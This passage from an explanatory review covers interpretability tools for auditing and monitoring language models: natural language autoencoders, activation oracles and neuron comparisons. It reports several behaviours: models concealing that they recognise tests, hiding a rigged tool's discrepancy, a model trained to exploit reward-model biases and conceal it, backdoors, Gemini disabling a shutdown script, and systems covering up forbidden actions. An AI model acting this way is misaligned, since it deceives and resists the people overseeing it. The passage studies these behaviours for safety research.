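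Ayonrinde and Jaburi say they offer no arguments that the principle is true, but they compare it with computational universality, the fact that any general-purpose computer can simulate any other, given enough time and memory. The comparison gives the principle limited support, because a person could in principle carry out every step of a model with 8 billion weights by hand without understanding anything. Each token would take roughly 16 billion additions and multiplications, or about 500 years at one per second.

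The weak form is more plausible, but explaining most of a model's behaviour may not be enough. An explanation could cover 99% of the behaviour and still omit a rare but dangerous response to a particular date. For safety, it would be more useful to know that the unexplained part cannot produce certain kinds of harm, but explanatory optimism does not imply this.

The argument survives as a claim about organisation. Accurate descriptions of the parts do not explain a network by themselves, because someone, human or machine, also has to propose how the parts work together and test the proposal. Nothing yet known guarantees that a short enough proposal exists for every important behaviour, or that a search will find it. Researchers have found and tested such accounts for particular tasks, so mechanistic interpretability is not misguided. But the argument does imply that one successful prediction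 of how a model behaves in unfamiliar conditions would be better evidence that someone understands it than raising the share of correctly labelled neurons from 90% to 99%.

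## What has worked in auditing and monitoring real models

In 2025, Anthropic's safety tests on Claude Sonnet 4.5 found that the rate of misaligned behaviour had unexpectedly dropped to 0%. The main reason was that the model had become much better at recognising tests, an ability called evaluation awareness, and it chose the most ethical action when it recognised one. Jack Lindsey's team at Anthropic compared the model's activations on a single pair of prompts, one suggesting a test and one not. When they subtracted the difference, called a steering vector, from the model's activations and reran the tests, the model misbehaved about 8% of the time. Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, point out that the team repaired a test that had stopped working even though they had a very incomplete understanding of what was happening inside the model.

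The experiment showed that nobody should have trusted the 0%, but the 8% does not measure how the model behaves outside tests. Subtracting a vector can have side effects, and several other vectors stopped the model from mentioning that it was in a test without making it blackmail anyone.

An audit examines a model before its release or after an incident, while a monitor checks it while it is in use. The UK AI Security Institute's *Technical primer* (2026) defines monitorability as how well people can tell what a system is doing, and whether it is working as intended, from its actions, outputs and other evidence. The easiest evidence to read is the text a model writes, including its written reasoning. When that text omits something important, the other place to look is the model's activations.

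### Turning an activation into text

A steering vector for evaluation awareness is useful to researchers who already suspect evaluation awareness. For cases where they don't know what to look for, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, introduced a method that describes an activation in ordinary sentences. Like a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a natural language autoencoder (NLA) compresses an activation and rebuilds it, but the compressed form is a piece of text. It works in four steps:

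1. The researchers run the model on a passage and record the activation vector h at one token, usually about two-thirds of the way through the layers. They scale it to length 1.
2. A copy of the model, the verbalizer, receives a fixed prompt asking for a description, with h in place of one token's vector. It writes a few short paragraphs.
3. Another copy, the reconstructor, keeps only the layers up to the one that h came from. It reads the description, without access to h, and produces a vector h′.
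4. Training adjusts both copies to reduce the error |h − h′|².

The reconstructor learns by ordinary regression, and the verbalizer by reinforcement learning. For the open models, the verbalizer writes several descriptions of each activation, and training makes the ones that lead to smaller errors more likely. Suppose the activation h is (0.6, 0.8). If one description leads to a reconstruction of (0.8, 0.6), the squared error is 0.04 + 0.04 = 0.08. If another leads to (1, 0), the error is 0.16 + 0.64 = 0.80, so the verbalizer becomes more likely to write descriptions like the first.

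The researchers report reconstruction quality as

share explained = 1 − average of |h − h′|² / average of |h − h̄|²

where h̄ is the average activation. If always guessing the average gives an error of 0.50 and the NLA's error is 0.15, the share explained is 0.7. The NLAs in the study reached 0.6 to 0.8.

This objective doesn't reward a description for being true or even readable. In early experiments, some verbalizers began producing garbled text while the reconstructions improved. The researchers therefore first trained both copies on summaries by Claude Opus 4.5, which was asked to list what a language model would be "thinking about" at the end of a passage. They also penalised the verbalizer for moving too far from its starting point. These steps keep the text readable, but the summaries build Claude's guesses about how models think into the method, and the researchers accept that this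 introduces unknown biases.

The two copies might also have developed a private code hidden in normal sentences. To check, the researchers paraphrased the descriptions, shuffled their points and translated them into French. The reconstructions became only slightly worse, so most of the information seems to be in the sentences' ordinary meaning.

### From a Russian reply to a fault in the training data

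Anthropic used NLAs to audit Claude Opus 4.6 before releasing it. An early version sometimes answered English prompts in another language. It once replied in Russian to a message that mentioned vodka, but the NLA's descriptions referred to Russian before the word "vodka" appeared. When the researchers changed "vodka" to "champagne", the model still answered in Russian. They then examined five conversations, each with a switch to a different language. In all five, the descriptions mentioned the right language well before the model used it, and hardly ever mentioned other foreign languages.

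The model appeared fixed on the user's supposed native language, so the researchers guessed that some training examples paired a prompt translated into English with a reply left in the original language. They searched the training data and found such examples. This is the audit's best evidence that NLAs are useful, because the descriptions led to a specific claim about something outside the model that anyone with access to the data could check.

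In another case, the researchers gave the model an arithmetic problem whose answer was 491 and a calculation tool rigged to return 492. The model reported 491 without mentioning the discrepancy. The descriptions suggested that it had worked out 491 before using the tool and relied on that answer. An attribution graph supported this, showing that features for "ends with 91" were active while the model was still reading the problem. Some descriptions also referred to deception, but only at the token where the model gave its answer, so the researchers concluded that it had registered the conflict but had not planned to deceive anyone. That conclusion is less secure than the account of the arithmetic, because the graph doesn't test what the model intended.

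The researchers also tested whether the descriptions capture something that affects behaviour. When Opus 4.6 was about to complete a couplet with "rabbit", they edited the description, replacing the rabbit with a mouse and changing the related rhymes to match. They ran the old and new descriptions through the reconstructor and added the difference between the two outputs to the model's activation. The model then rhymed with "mouse" or "house" about half the time. But the new description contained the word "mouse", so the edit might simply have promoted that word.

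A second edit avoids this problem. The researchers asked for a random odd number while the system prompt stated that even numbers earned a reward, and the model almost always gave an even number without mentioning the reward. They changed "reward" to "penalty" in the description of one token in the system prompt and made a steering vector from the difference. The model then chose odd numbers much more often, and a random vector had less effect. However, small changes to the prompt altered the model's choice, and the researchers could not reproduce its behaviour through the public version of the model.

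### Suspecting a test without mentioning it

In one of Anthropic's tests, a model learns that an engineer is about to replace it and that the engineer is having an affair. Opus 4.6 declined to blackmail the engineer. Its written reasoning did not mention a test, but the NLA's descriptions included the sentence "This feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me".

To measure how often a model is aware of being tested, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues took 50 random tokens from each response and counted the model as aware if the description of any one of them referred to an evaluation. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports that 16% of responses met this criterion in a test of destructive actions while coding, although the model never mentioned being tested. The figure was 26% for problems from SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, and below 1% for ordinary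 conversations on claude.ai.

Nobody can directly observe whether the model believes it is being tested, so the researchers checked whether the measure changed when that belief should change. The measure rose when they steered the model towards evaluation awareness and fell when they steered it away. They also made the prompts in eleven evaluations more realistic, for example by turning a chemistry exam question into a message from someone who had just run the experiment. The measure fell or stayed the same in all eleven, though several differences were small enough to be noise.

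These results support the direction of the measure but not its exact values. If each description had a 0.1% chance of mentioning an evaluation by mistake, checking 50 per response would wrongly flag 4.9% of responses. Sampling can also miss real signs. If only 1% of the tokens in a long response reveal awareness, a sample of 50 will contain none of them about 60% of the time. On the blackmail test, the model mentioned its suspicions more often than the NLA detected them.

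The measure may also count cases where a model recognises a familiar kind of problem but doesn't behave differently because of it. For example, one description that counted as aware noted that a problem was consistent with the "swebench task format".

### Finding a planted motive

In those cases, nobody knew the right answer in advance. For a test with a known answer, the researchers used a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that others at Anthropic had trained to have a hidden motive. Its training data included documents about an invented Oxford study, which listed 52 supposed biases of reward models, the systems that score a model's answers during training. One was a preference for recipes containing chocolate. Further training taught the model to exploit 47 of these biases and to conceal this.

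An AI agent then had to find the cause of the model's odd behaviour without access to the training data. It succeeded in 12% to 15% of attempts with an NLA, and in less than 3% without one, even when it had other interpretability tools. SAEs revealed individual biases, such as the one about chocolate, but not the general idea of exploiting a reward model.

The NLA helped the agent connect the model's odd habits but did not help it find significantly more of them. An agent without an NLA also did well when it could search only the data from the first stage of training, which contained the invented study. The researchers also changed the scoring rules from an earlier experiment to give credit for evidence from a model's internals. The change was reasonable because the old rules undervalued such evidence, but it favours a tool that produces it.

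If the attempts were independent, twenty audits with a 12% chance of success each would succeed at least once 92% of the time. But attempts can all fail for the same reason. The output of NLAs trained on a later layer mentioned particular biases but never reward models in general, so an agent using one of them would probably have kept missing the motive.

An audit that finds a hidden motive is much more informative than one that finds nothing. Suppose auditors think there is a 10% chance that a model has such a motive, and their method detects such a motive 15% of the time when it is present and never gives a false alarm. If they find nothing, the chance falls only to 8.6%. With a method that worked 99% of the time, it would fall to about 0.1%. So a tool can be worth using to find problems even if it gives auditors little reason to think that no others exist. The success rates come from motives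 that researchers planted, and a motive that arose by accident might be easier or harder to find.

### When a fluent description is false

NLA descriptions often contain made-up details. For the couplet about the rabbit, one description quoted the phrase "Wearing my white jacket", which was not in the prompt. The rate of false claims about the text stayed roughly constant during training, even as the reconstructions improved.

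The false claims are usually related to the subject of the passage. For example, given a passage about Korean historical records, the NLA named a real set of records that the passage did not mention. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that claims about themes were more reliable than claims about details, and that a claim was more likely to be true if it recurred in the descriptions of neighbouring tokens. Deleting true claims also harmed the reconstruction more than deleting false ones, but this effect was too noisy to show whether an individual claim was true.

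The researchers could check all these claims against the text, but they cannot check claims about what the model is planning or suspects that way, and those are the claims auditors care about most. The verbalizer is a capable language model, so it might infer a plausible motive that the activation does not contain. The forum post *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* objects that researchers cannot trace which part of an activation led to a description, and that the verbalizer can invent the thoughts they want to monitor. In practice, researchers have treated descriptions as hypotheses and tested them in other ways, as with the faulty training data. This works for an investigation but much less well for a monitor that has to raise an alarm at once.

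The compute required is another obstacle to monitoring. An NLA generates about 500 tokens for each activation, so describing every token of a 10,000-token conversation would take about five million tokens.

### Asking a question, and what a model can put into words

An activation oracle, a term Karvonen and colleagues introduced in December 2025, also reads activations and replies in words, but it answers a particular question, such as whether the model thinks it is in a test. Researchers train it on cases where they already know the answer. An oracle is more convenient than an NLA for checking a specific suspicion, but the question can suggest an answer. For example, an oracle asked whether the user is Russian can guess from the question, whereas an NLA that mentions Russian does so without that hint.

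Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained their own oracles with a simple method. Rewording the questions shifted the oracles' scores by up to 10%, and the oracles confidently made up answers. Starting from a trained verbalizer produced better oracles than starting from the unmodified model. Preparing the model by training it to reproduce the text before an activation took less compute and often worked about as well.

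Both methods may miss information that a model cannot put into words. For example, a model with a backdoor behaves differently when its input contains a particular trigger, but it may be unable to describe that trigger even when other methods can detect it.

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, the July 2026 study that introduced the J-lens, reported that Claude keeps a small set of representations that it can report on and reason with. "Global workspace" is a term from cognitive science for a limited store of information that many mental processes can use. This describes Claude at a higher level than neurons, because it concerns what information is available for reasoning, regardless of which neurons carry it. If this is right, monitoring a small part of a model's activity could reveal a good deal about its reasoning, but might miss a harmful habit that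 operated outside this set.

### Using the model's own neurons

NLAs, oracles and SAEs all require researchers to train something extra. In the second part of their study, Shone and Dunlap tested whether the neurons of open models could do some of the same work without extra training. A Claude agent or a simple similarity search chose the neurons, using the passages that activated them most, automated descriptions, and J-lens readings of what each neuron adds to the residual stream.

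The neurons generally detected harmful text better than searching for keywords or similar passages did, but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples. They are therefore most useful for detecting a new kind of harm that nobody has yet collected examples of. Adding a neuron's output vector to the residual stream steered the model about as well as trained methods did.

Comparing each neuron in a fine-tuned model (one trained further for a particular purpose) with the same neuron in the original model also helped an auditor find hidden behaviours. Shone and Dunlap tried this on models with backdoors, models that had become broadly misaligned after narrow training, and models that had picked up traits from another model's seemingly unrelated output. They found that fine-tuning reuses functions that neurons already had, so a description of a neuron in the original model can still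 help explain what changed. However, the method requires the original model, which outsiders often don't have.

They applied the same comparison to models that other researchers had trained to forget hazardous cybersecurity knowledge. Most of the methods they tested appeared to hide the knowledge through backdoor-like mechanisms instead of removing it. Testing these models only with questions could have missed this, because a model can fail to answer whether the knowledge is hidden or gone.

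### Two teams change course

By the time of these studies, Google DeepMind's interpretability team had stopped treating complete reverse engineering as its main goal. The team had spent much of 2024 on SAEs, measuring progress by how accurately and sparsely the SAEs rebuilt activations. According to *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, after six months the team had learned little about whether SAEs could make any activation readable, because nobody knew how much a somewhat smaller error mattered. The team learned much more from practical tests, including the one on harmful intent in which a linear probe outperformed SAEs.

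The team now chooses a goal that matters for the safety of advanced AI, then finds a task on current models that indicates progress towards it. It tries the simplest methods first. In one investigation, Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that would have shut it down before it finished some mathematics problems. The researchers read its written reasoning, which suggested that conflicting instructions had confused it. When they told it clearly that shutting down took priority, it always complied, so they did not need to examine its activations.

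The team had other reasons for the change. Models now do more by using tools and writing long chains of reasoning, which existing methods handle poorly. The errors in learned dictionaries show no sign of disappearing, and self-repair makes ablations hard to interpret. The team thinks an additional researcher would probably achieve more by working on something other than full reverse engineering, but does not claim that it is impossible or should stop. It also acknowledges that practical tasks can mislead. For example, a lie detector that recognises only open admissions of lying could score perfectly on a bad test.

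Anthropic's team announced a similar change a year later, for reasons that came more directly from incidents. Lindsey writes that Claude and other AI systems had attacked real people's computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions. To investigate such cases, people often need to know what the model was "thinking" when it acted. Claude Mythos 5.2 is also much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing down its reasoning. OpenAI has reported that the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor than that of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Anthropic now monitors deployed models with tools that translate activations into text, although the team does not consider them reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. The team also continues basic research on how models think and generalise.

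### Why some still want the whole explanation

One reader who replied to *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* on the Alignment Forum argued that planning research around its expected impact steers people away from important discoveries. Newton and Darwin could not have predicted how their theories would be used, and might have dropped them if they had needed results within ten years. Another reader answered that nearly all progress comes from modest improvements. Both can be right about the history of science, but that leaves open how a safety team with a few years to work should divide its time.

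*The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* argues more specifically that work on a model's internals has to compete on practical tasks with methods that don't have its overhead. The research that survives is then whatever scored well, whether or not it helped anyone understand the model. The post also argues that NLAs fail both as a source of understanding and as a practical tool. That seems too harsh on the practical side, since an NLA led Anthropic to a real fault in its training data, but it is fair to say that nobody knows how the verbalizer arrives at its descriptions.

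Cammarata is more hopeful about the full project. DeepMind's team listed superposition as an obstacle to reverse engineering, so if Cammarata is right about neurons, the team had one less reason to change course. Self-repair and the difficulty of following a model through thousands of steps would remain obstacles.

Full explanation would also help most where current audits are weakest, in determining whether a model has problems that nobody has found. DeepMind's team wants to judge ambitious work by its results on tasks, like everything else, but a task that rewards auditors for finding a planted motive does not measure how well they can rule out undiscovered problems. A better task would give auditors a mixture of models, some with hidden motives and some without, and score how well their stated confidence matches the truth when they report that a model has none.
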